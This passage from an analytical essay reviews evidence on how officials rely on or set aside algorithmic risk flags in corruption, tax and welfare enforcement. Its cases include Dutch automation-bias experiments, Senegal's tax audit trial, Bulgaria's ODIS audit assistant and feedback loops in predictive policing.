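The second study's evidence for selective adherence is weaker than it first appears. The gap between 8.6% and 12.3% is narrowly significant, and only in a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.042, against 0.083 for a two-sided test). The one-sided test is legitimate because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction beforehand. Most of the gap also comes from the people who received human advice. Among them, the Moroccan name raised dismissals from 6.2% to 12.9%,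 compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% among those who received an algorithm's advice. This difference between the two groups could be due to chance. It is fair to conclude that people used advice selectively, but much less clear that they did so with an algorithm's advice in particular.

Albright also found that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. This provides some support for selective adherence among real judges, although they may have seen differences between the cases that the score did not capture.

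Among the civil servants, both results changed direction. They followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the human experts, and they were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Training might have made them fairer than other citizens, though plenty of research has found that professional officials discriminate too. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they should, since a government-linked panel had invited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc instead favour the explanation that a national scandal over exactly this kind of discrimination had just brought down the government.

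### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal concerned welfare enforcement rather than corruption. The tax authority used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk benefit applications, with nationality as one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask families for more information. The authority wrongly accused large numbers of families, mostly with dual nationality, of fraud and ordered them to pay back as much as tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up under the strain. The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

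Human review was part of this system, but it did not correct the model's bias. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that both the automated selection and the officials' individual investigations were discriminatory, so by its account the officials added to the bias.

It is harder to say why officials accepted the flags. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as an illustration of selective adherence, with officials accepting flags that matched a stereotype. But the same thing could have happened if officials trusted every flag equally, or if they would have singled out the same families without any model. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how the same employees handled flagged families who had only Dutch nationality, and how they chose cases before the algorithm. The scandal is strong evidence that an institution can rely on a bad risk model for a long time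 even when people check its output, but it is only weak evidence of those people's reasoning.

The scandal helps explain the third experiment. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of government algorithms. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance. That fits the idea that news of the scandal made people wary, although people who missed such a major story may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

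### From teachers to auditors

The teacher experiments show that telling people a score came from an algorithm does not make them disregard contradictory evidence they have already read. This is relevant to the later steps of a corruption case, where a prosecutor or disciplinary board has a file to read and a person's job is at stake.

Participants in the teacher task saw the contrary evidence in a line or two on the same screen, but an auditor deciding whether to open a case on a flagged contract has to request invoices and phone the buyer to find out whether there is any. Automation bias includes failing to look for such evidence, which a task that shows participants everything cannot detect. Starting an inquiry is also a much smaller step than dismissing a teacher, so people who would refuse to dismiss a teacher over a 4 might readily start an inquiry over one.

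The task also leaves out workplace conditions. Participants had no backlog, no supervisor and no history with the scoring system, and nobody would blame them for a bad choice. If deference comes mainly from those conditions, a study like this would miss it.

Nobody knows which teacher the participants should have dismissed. Most of them overrode the scores, although they had read that the scores were 95% accurate. That may have been good judgement, or they may have ignored a useful tool. The experiment compares trust in machines with trust in experts but does not measure whether either was deserved.

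In a preregistered experiment reported in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 public managers gave equal weight to AI and human advice on hiring, and may have preferred the AI's advice after a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed frontline public workers who use algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews probably understate deference, because few professionals will admit that they follow a tool without question.

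Officials' responses may also depend on how high or low the score is. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If corruption investigators behave the same way, they will react most to a "99%" beside a name, which can be badly misleading when corruption is rare.

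Experiments with auditors have so far taken place in private firms. Yamoah (2026) reports that highly experienced auditors react with aversion to AI-supported advice, and argues that such advice threatens their professional identity. In one of the experiments, described by Gies Business (2026), some auditors first wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest, and all then worked through a case that contained partly AI-based information. The premise of the research is that experts trust AI too little. Holmstrom and Peters predict a different harm in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, a proposal for two experiments that has no results yet. They expect auditors who automate work with generative AI to feel less motivated and then judge less well in the next task.

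### Advice that comes with reasons

Officials can easily override a number from 1 to 10, but they may find a language model's answer more persuasive because it comes in fluent prose, often with sources.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers chose in advance which questions would come with correct suggestions, to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

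The chatbot raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%, but its incorrect suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. On 35 questions for which some caseworkers received an incorrect suggestion, those who saw one got about 19% right, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 38% for caseworkers without a chatbot. On the easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 30%, meaning that many caseworkers gave up an answer they would probably have found on their own.

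The caseworkers also ignored good advice. When the suggestions were always right, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. By their own estimate, they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, with no clear difference between good and bad chatbots. Their opinion of its accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They seem to have settled on a fixed amount of trust, which was too much for a poor chatbot and too little for an excellent one, so over-reliance is only part of the problem.

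These results look very different from the Dutch ones, possibly because the Dutch participants could see contrary evidence, while the caseworkers had been asked not to use outside tools and had only their memory to check the chatbot against. The study also did not test wrong suggestions from a human colleague, and a confident colleague might have done just as much damage. Finally, these caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide who gets benefits or investigate anyone.

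The clearest evidence on how cited sources affect people's judgment comes from doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians a language model that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physicians first answered each question without the model. They then saw its answer and the cited passages, judged whether the passages supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

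In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. In most of those 23 decisions, a citation that was on topic but didn't prove the point was apparently enough to make the physician abandon a correct answer.

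The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it, in which case the citation didn't cause the change of mind. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that showing sources will make people check them.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task oneself. An explanation such as "the deadline was four days", with a link to the notice, takes seconds to check. An equally readable explanation, such as "the technical requirements favour a single supplier", may take an engineer a day to check.

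A poor decision can also come with a good explanation. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's result and justify doing so in writing. Its coherent justifications were a source of misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The evaluation had no human reviewers, so it shows only that the risk exists, not how many investigators would be misled.

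### Bulgaria's audit assistant

Bulgaria's National Audit Office announced in November 2026 that it would use a tool of this kind, ODIS, in its 2027 audits of public procurement. ODIS is an assistant built with the research institute INSAIT on a Bulgarian language model called BgGPT. It collects a tender's documents from the national procurement portal and proposes answers to the auditor's questions. According to 24 Chasa's *Сметната палата ще ползва изкуствен интелект при одити на обществени поръчки*, the proposed answers come with reasoning and references so that auditors can check them.

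ODIS can also flag possible departures from procurement law, which may be unrelated to corruption. Fakti.bg reports that only the auditors decide whether a departure is a violation. The module has passed a test in real conditions, and all auditors who check the legality of procurement are to be trained. ODIS is early by international standards. Petel.bg's *Изкуствен интелект ще подпомага одиторите на Сметната палата при проверки* reports that in May 2026 the audit office's president, Dimitar Glavchev, described most comparable systems in OECD countries as pilots.

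Glavchev expects ODIS to halve the time it takes to check a tender, which now ranges from two days to more than a week. When the office presented the pilot in November 2025, it hoped to cut the time from four days to one, according to Novinata.bg's *INSAIT и Сметната палата представиха платформа за одит на обществени поръчки*. Much of the saving could come from less searching and copying, which would be no loss. But Glavchev also wants auditors to handle more audits. If the schedule assumes the full saving, an auditor who opens every reference will fall behind one who doesn't, and the references will mostly provide reassurance instead of being checked.

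ODIS is probably riskier when it reports no problem than when it flags one. An auditor who alleges a violation has to defend it against the buyer's objections, so a wrong accusation has a fair chance of being caught, but nobody objects to a clean result. If the assistant overlooks a tailored requirement and cites a passage that seems to show compliance, the auditor has little reason to read the other 200 pages. Missing the violation this way would be an error of omission, and no experiment has yet measured how often auditors make it.

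Most mistaken findings would not lead to a trial. Fakti.bg's *The National Audit Office found errors worth nearly 3.4 billion leva* reports that the office completed 360 audits in 2025 and drew up 169 formal acts for procurement violations, but sent only two audit reports to prosecutors and three to the Anti-Corruption Commission. Deferring to software still carries a legal risk. Zerilli argues in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials may act improperly if they let software make decisions that a statute assigns to them. An auditor who signs whatever ODIS proposes would be letting it decide the conclusions, even though they formally remain the auditor's.

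### How strong the case is

There is only weak evidence that officials have a general automation bias, meaning that they believe a machine because it is a machine. Three Dutch experiments with 2,854 people did not find one, and public managers gave AI and human advice the same weight. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found evidence of the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired workers from Amazon's online task marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake, while all four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work.

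Training may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. This result may not hold for anti-corruption investigators, and even an 8% rate would mean many wrong decisions at an agency with tens of thousands of alerts to process.

The case is much stronger for the narrower claim that people follow bad advice when they can't easily check it, when it comes with something that looks like proof, or when disagreeing could harm them. The caseworkers, the physicians and the bail judges each illustrate one of these conditions, though only the caseworker study randomly assigned the advice and deliberately made some of it wrong. All three conditions are common in corruption work, where the evidence is in other people's bank accounts and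 an ignored flag stays on record.

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the law names. That emphasis looks lopsided, because caseworkers and experienced auditors often resist good advice. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, workers who received risk scores did not direct more of their investigations at the children with the highest scores, yet outcomes improved.

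## When officials set flags aside

The child protection workers may have been right not to concentrate on the highest scores, since a caseworker who has met a family knows things that no database contains. But an official who wants to protect a friend can also claim to know better than the software. To tell whether officials are right, researchers need results for both the cases officials prefer and the ones they avoid. Most of the useful evidence comes from taxation, where such results are easier to get because an audit ends in a sum of money.

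### The tax audit experiment in Senegal

Until 2017, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited, guided by habits such as skipping firms with low turnover or a recent audit rather than by a formula. From 2018, a risk score chose half of the annual programme and inspectors chose the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the algorithm than those they had chosen themselves. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The audits targeted tax evasion by firms, and corruption was involved only if an inspector took money to overlook it.

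An earlier draft, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), describes the selection in detail. Inspectors first submitted the firms they wanted to audit. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by risk score and usually took the same number from the top, moving down the list whenever the inspectors had already picked a firm. A committee at the tax administration removed some firms, including a few state-owned companies. The programme covered full audits, in which a team may spend weeks at the firm's premises, and desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. The researchers also added some randomly chosen firms to the desk audits.

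The risk score was a rule-based index of four "discrepancies" and six "anomalies". A discrepancy is a mismatch between a firm's tax return and what others reported about the firm, for example when customs records imply more sales than it declared. An anomaly is a figure that is unusual among similar firms, such as a very low profit margin. Discrepancies counted for more, because a low margin may only mean the owner runs the business badly. The researchers also tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. It predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators but was much harder to interpret, so they kept the index.

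Inspectors could tell which cases were not their own, because their spreadsheets marked those as "New methods". The director general urged them to follow a suggested order that mixed both kinds, but nobody could enforce it. According to the draft's counts for 2018 to 2020, inspectors started 304 of the 533 full audits that they or their superiors had chosen (57%) and 198 of the 451 that the algorithm had chosen (44%). They also started 419 full audits that had not been in the programme, so nearly half of the full audits they started came from outside the process that the experiment was meant to improve.

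### Why the inspectors did better

Inspectors preferred bigger firms. In the 2019 programme, the firms they chose had declared an average turnover of 463 million CFA francs (about $800,000), compared with 290 million for those the algorithm chose. The algorithm reasonably treated a very low declared turnover as a warning sign, since a firm can evade tax by hiding its sales. But a truly tiny firm owes little even if it is guilty, and inspectors almost never chose firms that declared less than about 16 million francs a year.

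Inspectors probably also knew things that the score could not include. Customs records, government payments and other third-party data existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the 2022 draft, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such data and less likely at firms without them. Without outside records, the score relies on odd patterns in figures the firm supplied. An inspector who specialises in one sector or district might know that a warehouse is far busier than its owner's tax return suggests. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, 2018), a presentation of the project's plans, noted that discretion lets inspectors use soft information, at the risk of misjudgment, bias and corruption.

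A less flattering explanation is that inspectors worked harder on the cases they had chosen themselves. In the 2019 data, they spent an average of 41 days on each of their own cases and 19 on each of the algorithm's, although these averages mix full and desk audits. Brockmeyer, in a 2024 seminar abstract, presents the shorter audits as a saving in time and staff. But an inspector who expects to find nothing may also stop looking early, which makes finding anything less likely. The 2022 draft acknowledges that inspectors were free to divide their effort unevenly, since the experiment did not change their pay or career incentives.

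A lack of explanation was probably not the problem. For a random subset of desk audits, the researchers gave inspectors the main reasons behind a firm's score or a readable file of its data. This made inspectors about 3.5 percentage points more likely to start the audit, but they did not find more evasion.

Bachas and colleagues consider the results consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. A better model would not have fixed the programme, because most of the facts it needed were not in the files.

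### Whether the algorithm reduced bribery

If inspectors had been skipping firms that bribed them, or choosing firms they could extort, handing half the choice to an algorithm should have reduced corruption. It did not, but bribery is hard to measure. In the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) planned to ask taxpayers about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. The team later surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of which had recently been audited.

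A firm that got a smaller tax bill by paying a bribe has little reason to report it in a survey, so a modest fall in corruption could easily have gone unnoticed.

The algorithm also changed only which firms were audited. The same inspectors ran the audits and sent each firm a first estimate of what it owed, which they discussed with the firm and usually reduced. In the office that handles lawyers, doctors and other professionals, the confirmed amount in full audits averaged 57% of the first estimate. Much of that reduction may be legitimate, because firms can produce missing documents, but this is also when a bribe would be most useful. An inspector could still have asked for one, however the firm had been selected.

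The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that the firms rated algorithm-selected audits less positively than those selected by inspectors.

### An estimate that kept changing

The evasion figure has changed a lot between versions of the research.

| Version | How much less likely inspectors were to do the algorithm's audits | Evasion found by the algorithm's audits |
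|---|---|---|
| 2022 draft | 4 points | Similar rate |
| 2024 seminar abstract | Less likely (no figure) | Similar amount |
| Earlier 2025 version | 18 points | 89% less |
| Latest version | 17 points | 47% less |

The 4-point gap covers full and desk audits together, and the gap for full audits alone was about 12 points. The 2022 draft used partial data on audit results, which the researchers planned to replace with hand-digitised records, so later changes in the estimates are unsurprising. The change from 89% to 47% is harder to dismiss because Bachas and colleagues had published the higher figure under the same World Bank paper number.

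In a January 2026 review for the World Bank, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main text. This makes a computing error unlikely but does not test the researchers' decisions about how to measure evasion. It seems safe to say that inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits and the algorithm was no better than they were at finding evasion. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the gap.

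### Property values in Dakar

Officials did much worse than an algorithm at another tax task in Senegal, estimating the market rent of properties. Owners owe an annual tax on that rent, whether or not they let the property. Most rental agreements are informal and the tax administration had no reliable price data, so officials visited properties to make their own estimates.

In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 small neighbourhoods of Dakar, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In 47 of them, officials set property values by their own judgment. In the other 47, an algorithm calculated the values from satellite images and from property features that officials had recorded on tablets. The researchers also tried a version of the algorithm that used only remotely collected data. Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties,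 which provided a benchmark close to a right answer that the Dutch teacher experiments lacked.

The algorithm that used features recorded by officials reduced the average gap from the benchmark by 45% compared with officials' judgment. The version that used no input from officials did better, reducing the gap by 56%, because officials had recorded some of the features wrongly. Anti-corruption software has the same weakness if the people it monitors also enter its data.

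Officials undervalued expensive properties the most. Under their valuations, the effective tax rate was 3.8% for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7% for the most expensive fifth, although the tax code implied 4.4% and 8.6%. Two tests suggest that ignorance caused this pattern, although bribes from rich owners could also produce it. When officials estimated values from photographs, with nothing to gain, they undervalued expensive properties in much the same way. In the field, the pattern was similar whether or not they had met the owner.

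These tests make widespread bribery an unlikely explanation, though they cannot rule out individual deals. They also showed that officials valued the same photographed property 31% lower when the description said its owner was retired, a bias unrelated to money.

The officials were, however, less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, and seemed to make better use of local information there. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest having officials value those properties if the government wants to avoid overcharging their owners, and using the algorithm for the rest.

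Two differences may explain why officials outperformed the algorithm in the audit study but did worse than it in the property study. Knebelmann and colleagues note that the audit inspectors were highly skilled. The property algorithm was also built on better data. The researchers calibrated it on 4,916 professional valuations, whereas the designers of the audit score had no comparable measure of how much tax each firm was evading. The benchmark for the property study came from the same kind of assessor as the calibration data, which helped the algorithm. But it still outperformed the officials on properties left out of the calibration, as did versions calibrated on values from the researchers' own surveys.

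Most corruption software is more like the audit score than the property algorithm, because nobody can send an assessor to measure how corrupt 4,916 contracts are.

### Better choices on paper in Italy

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used about 19 million Italian tax returns from sole proprietors and 257,701 past audits. They trained a random forest to predict how much evasion an audit would find, then calculated the effect of replacing the tax agency's least promising 10% of audits with an equal number chosen by the algorithm. Detected evasion would have risen by as much as 39%, and the amount actually paid back by 29%. An earlier working paper with the same title put the increase in detected evasion at 38%, the figure others often repeat.

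Nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found, a problem known as selective labels. Battaglini and colleagues got around this by using the fact that the agency has five years to audit a return. If officials passed over a return in 2010 but audited it in 2012, the 2012 audit shows what a 2010 audit would have found, because the return had not changed. The algorithm picked its replacements from returns that officials had passed over at first and audited later.

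Dropping the worst 10% of audits would have reduced detected evasion by only 3.1%. To produce a 39% gain, the replacements must have yielded about four times as much as an average audit. But officials had eventually chosen to audit all of the replacement returns, so the algorithm was picking the best from a pool that people had already filtered. It might do less well among the great majority of returns, which nobody audits. If the replacements yielded only as much as an average audit, the gain would fall to 6.5%.

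The exercise also used only past data, so inspectors had no chance to ignore the algorithm. In Senegal, inspectors ignored many of the choices an algorithm made. The Italian result is good evidence that officials waste some of their audits and that a model can identify which ones, but the 39% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

Customs results from Paraguay, summarised by the International Growth Centre, are also encouraging. A risk algorithm raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by around 70%. At those rates, customs officials would find about 22 frauds in 30 inspections, where they previously needed 100 inspections to find 18.

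### Correct flags that lead nowhere

Officials may also set a flag aside because they cannot act on it, even if they believe it. In one Indian state, machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, fake suppliers that sell fraudulent tax deductions. According to the International Growth Centre, this did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The models were trained on proxies for fraud that did not match the legal grounds for action, and audit teams were short of time and staff.

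Volunteers in a Brazilian project called Operação Serenata de Amor built a program, Rosie, to check the expense claims of members of the lower house of Congress. Rosie looked for signs of possible corruption, such as an unusually expensive meal or claims from distant cities on the same day. Its evidence was often too thin for prosecutors. A receipt can show that a lunch cost far too much, but not who ate it or whether the politician knew the claim was false.

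A prosecutor may be right to decline such a case, since a criminal charge needs proof of intent and the sum may be tiny, but that doesn't show the flag was wrong. To find out, somebody has to ask the politician for an explanation or call the restaurant, and it is expensive for a prosecutor's office to do that. Rosie's flags were better suited to the parliamentary staff who approve reimbursements, though those staff have to question the politicians they work for.

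In Ukraine, the State Audit Service decides whether to examine a flagged tender. Public bodies buy through an electronic system called Prozorro, where automatic risk indicators mark suspicious tenders for the service. Civic groups also look for violations through DOZORRO, a monitoring platform run by Transparency International Ukraine, and can report them to the authorities. The law lists the automatic indicators as one ground for monitoring a tender, alongside reports from public bodies, the media and civic groups. Auditors may therefore monitor a tender because it was flagged, but they do not have to.

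The share of flags that auditors follow up is not enough to judge their choices. If they open one flagged tender in 20, they may be skipping trivial paperwork errors and picking the tenders with the most money at stake, as Senegal's inspectors did with firms. They could just as well be picking small buyers who will not fight back. To find out which, someone would have to compare the skipped tenders with the chosen ones by value, type of violation and buyer, and then audit some of the skipped ones.

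### Knowledge and motive

These cases suggest that overriding a flag helps when officials have information missing from the data and does harm otherwise. The inspectors in Senegal seem to have known a good deal about firms for which the score drew on little outside data. The property officials in Dakar knew little about expensive homes and would have done better to leave them to the algorithm.

Overriding flags should also do harm when officials have something to hide, but there is less evidence for this. Neither study from Senegal found that corruption explained officials' behavior, though both had only indirect ways of detecting it. The argument rests mostly on common sense. An auditor who has taken a contractor's money will dismiss a correct flag, and one who fears the contractor's political friends may do the same.

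The experience that helps an anti-corruption official judge a flag often also creates bad motives for dismissing it. An auditor who has checked a town's road contracts for ten years may know that one company always bids alone because it owns the only asphalt plant nearby, but may also have become friends with the owner in that time. The auditor can give the same reason for dismissing the flag whatever the motive. A colleague can check in an afternoon whether there is another asphalt plant nearby, but has no easy way to check a claim that the company is trustworthy.

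Officials may also learn less from experience in corruption work than in tax. A tax inspector who picks a firm learns within months whether the audit found anything, but an investigator who dismisses a flag usually never learns whether the contract was corrupt, and can repeat the same mistake for years without finding out.

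## How flags change which cases are investigated

Investigators never see most contracts. Ukraine's public bodies made more than 3.6 million purchases in one year, while the State Audit Service monitored 12,191 tenders, according to an opinion piece in the Kyiv Independent. That is about one purchase in 300, although the monitored tenders made up a fifth of the money. Choosing which tenders to monitor therefore also means leaving nearly all other purchases unexamined.

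### From threshold to agenda

Suppose an audit office has the staff for 200 audits a year, and its software flags every contract that scores above 0.7. If 5,000 contracts are flagged and the auditors start with the highest scores, they will stop at the 200th contract, which might have a score of 0.94. The real threshold is then 0.94, and a contract that scores 0.90 goes unaudited, just like one with no flag. If three auditors leave, or the software starts to cover more contracts, the real threshold rises, even though nobody has decided that contracts scoring 0.94 are no longer suspicious.

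Chile's national comptroller, which audits public bodies, used a ranking of this sort in 2011 and 2012. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) reports that each body had a secret "importance score" based on size measures such as budget and staff. For bodies it considered medium-risk, the comptroller divided the range of scores within each of its own departments into three equal parts (low, medium and high). One very large body could therefore raise the cutoffs and push others in the same department into a lower group.

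Being just above a cutoff instead of just below it raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points, though the bodies on either side were almost the same size. This jump was between low and medium importance in 2011 and between medium and high in 2012, because the audit rate for the medium group depended on how many auditors were available that year. A mid-sized hospital could therefore go from a likely audit to an unlikely one without changing anything it did.

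### What falls off the list

A tip from a bookkeeper has no risk score. If flagged contracts fill all 200 audit slots, an auditor can pursue the tip only by dropping a flagged contract, and may have to explain why.

That could be a bad trade. Tips exposed 43% of the cases in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, more than any other means of detection. About a third of the tips came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. However, only 16% of the cases involved government organisations, and the survey covers only detected frauds. Tips may be rarer in bribery cases, but they may also matter more there because the paperwork looks legitimate.

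Some corruption leaves no trace in the data the software analyzes. Procurement data will not show that an inspector took cash to overlook a violation, or that an official's nephew collected "profit" on a sham investment. The software cannot score such conduct, so investigators working from a ranked list are likely to pass over it as they would a low-scoring case.

The law can also create gaps in monitoring. Kuts (2023) explains in *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring* that Ukraine's procurement law allowed auditors to monitor only formal procurement procedures. This excluded simplified purchases and direct contracts, which buyers award without using the electronic bidding system, though separate rules applied under martial law.

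An office that replaces tips with flags gains cases that left a data trail but that no witness would have reported. It loses cases known only through witnesses. Nobody has measured whether it gains more cases than it loses.

### The red rows in Punjab

It is hard to tell whether a flag itself changes what officials do, because flagged cases are usually worse to begin with. Some of the clearest evidence comes from health inspections in Pakistan, where the problem was absent staff, not corruption.

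Government inspectors in the province of Punjab visit rural clinics and record who is at work. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the health department to replace the inspectors' paper forms with a phone app, which sent the results to an online dashboard for senior officials. The researchers randomly chose 18 of 35 districts to receive the system. In those districts, the dashboard showed an inspection report in red if three or more of a clinic's staff (usually seven) were absent. Only the research team knew the exact rule.

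The dashboard listed the inspections with or without a red mark, so the mark added emphasis but no new facts. Clinics with three people missing are also not much worse than clinics with two, so it is reasonable to compare the two groups. When survey staff later arrived unannounced, they found a doctor present at 23.6% of the clinics without a red mark and about 41.3% of those with one. Attendance by other staff did not clearly change. The researchers did not observe what the senior officials did, but their partners in government thought the officials had most likely reprimanded the doctors in charge.

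The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate is based on only 130 reports from 112 clinics and the margin of error puts it between about 2 and 34 percentage points. The researchers randomised the app but not the red marks, and the two groups differed on four of 18 background measures, though not on earlier doctor attendance. The effect also lost statistical significance when they added clinics further from the cutoff. However, it appeared across a wide range of time windows, and similar comparisons found no such pattern at cutoffs where the colour did not change.

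It is also unclear where the extra attention came from. A supervisor with an hour a week for phone calls might call the red clinics instead of the others. If so, part of the gap would come from neglect of clinics with two people missing, and total attendance would have risen less than the comparison suggests.

Attention can also fade. Six months after some districts began using the app, 52% of their clinics had been inspected in the previous month, compared with 26% elsewhere. After a year, the figures were 34% and 24%, a difference that could be due to chance.

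The effect of the red marks also seems to have depended on local politics. They raised doctor attendance by 35.9 points in the most politically competitive third of constituencies and had no apparent effect in the least competitive third. VoxDev's *Politics and patronage exacerbate public sector absenteeism* adds that officials could improve attendance only among doctors without political connections. Callen and colleagues treat these differences as speculative, but they fit the officials' reports of political interference. Among the officials, 44% said a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to punish an employee.

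### How past cases pick the next ones

Flags can create a feedback loop in which they direct investigations, and the results of those investigations train the system that produces the next flags.

In a hypothetical example, agencies A and B are the same size, and 10% of contracts are corrupt in each. The records show 60 past cases at A and 40 at B, perhaps because A once had an unusually keen auditor. An office that can do 100 audits divides them in the same proportion, 60 at A and 40 at B. On average, it finds 6 corrupt contracts at A and 4 at B. The records now show 66 cases at A and 44 at B, still a 60–40 split, and the office may take this as proof that its ranking was right.

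If the office sends all 100 audits to the top-ranked agency, it finds 10 cases at A and none at B. The table shows the average totals if it keeps doing the same thing.

| Rounds of 100 audits | Audits in proportion to past cases | All audits at A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 60, B 40 (60% at A) | A 60, B 40 (60% at A) |
| After 1 | A 66, B 44 (60% at A) | A 70, B 40 (64% at A) |
| After 5 | A 90, B 60 (60% at A) | A 110, B 40 (73% at A) |
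| After 10 | A 120, B 80 (60% at A) | A 160, B 40 (80% at A) |

If the model trains only on recent years, B soon disappears from the data altogether.

If audits are proportional, the office could discover its mistake by dividing cases by audits, since 6 in 60 and 4 in 40 are both 10%. It can't make this comparison when all the audits are at A, because it has no audit results from B.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) formally analysed the problem for software that decides where to send police patrols. They imagine an urn in which each ball stands for a past incident, red for neighbourhood A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

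When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value:

long-run share of A ~ Beta(n_A, n_B)

Here n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls, and the Beta distribution describes how likely each possible share is. The true crime rate does not appear in the formula. Starting from 60 and 40, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 69%, but starting from 6 and 4, it could settle almost anywhere from 30% to 86%. If an anti-corruption office has few past cases, chance results from its first audits could therefore permanently skew its data.

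When the crime rates differ, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

(n_A × λ_A) ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are now the current numbers of balls and λ is each neighbourhood's crime rate. The neighbourhood with more crime gains slightly more than its current share each time, and those gains accumulate. With rates of 10% and 11%, a split in line with crime would be about 48 to 52, but in the long run the model sends every patrol to the second neighbourhood.

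The shift towards that long-run result can be extremely slow. Starting from 50 balls of each colour, the formula implies that it would take about 7,000 further discoveries to move the split from 50–50 to 40–60. For an audit office that finds ten cases a year, the split it inherited and a rule that sends all its auditors to the top of the list matter more than this drift.

The drift is faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols using drug-crime data from Oakland, California, gradually dropping older incidents. Within 1,000 simulated days, all patrols were going to the same one of two neighbourhoods, although the estimated crime rates justified only a 57–43 split.

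Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they can come from places where no officer has been. In the model, these reports did not remove the loop, even under the optimistic assumption that residents report crime at its true rate. Tips could weaken the loop for an audit office too, so an office that lets flags crowd out tips loses both cases and a check on its data. Ensign and colleagues' correction gives a discovery less weight the more often officers visit the place. This is much like dividing cases by audits, and it also requires some visits everywhere.

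The urn model uses only a count for each place. A score like MARA's uses dozens of features, so it might spread a past bias to similar officials in other agencies instead of concentrating it in one. No full feedback loop seems to have been documented in an anti-corruption agency, but the conditions for one are common. U4's *Government by AI* (2025) also warns that past sanctions may have been politically motivated. A model trained on them would keep flagging the same people for investigation after the original motive had gone.

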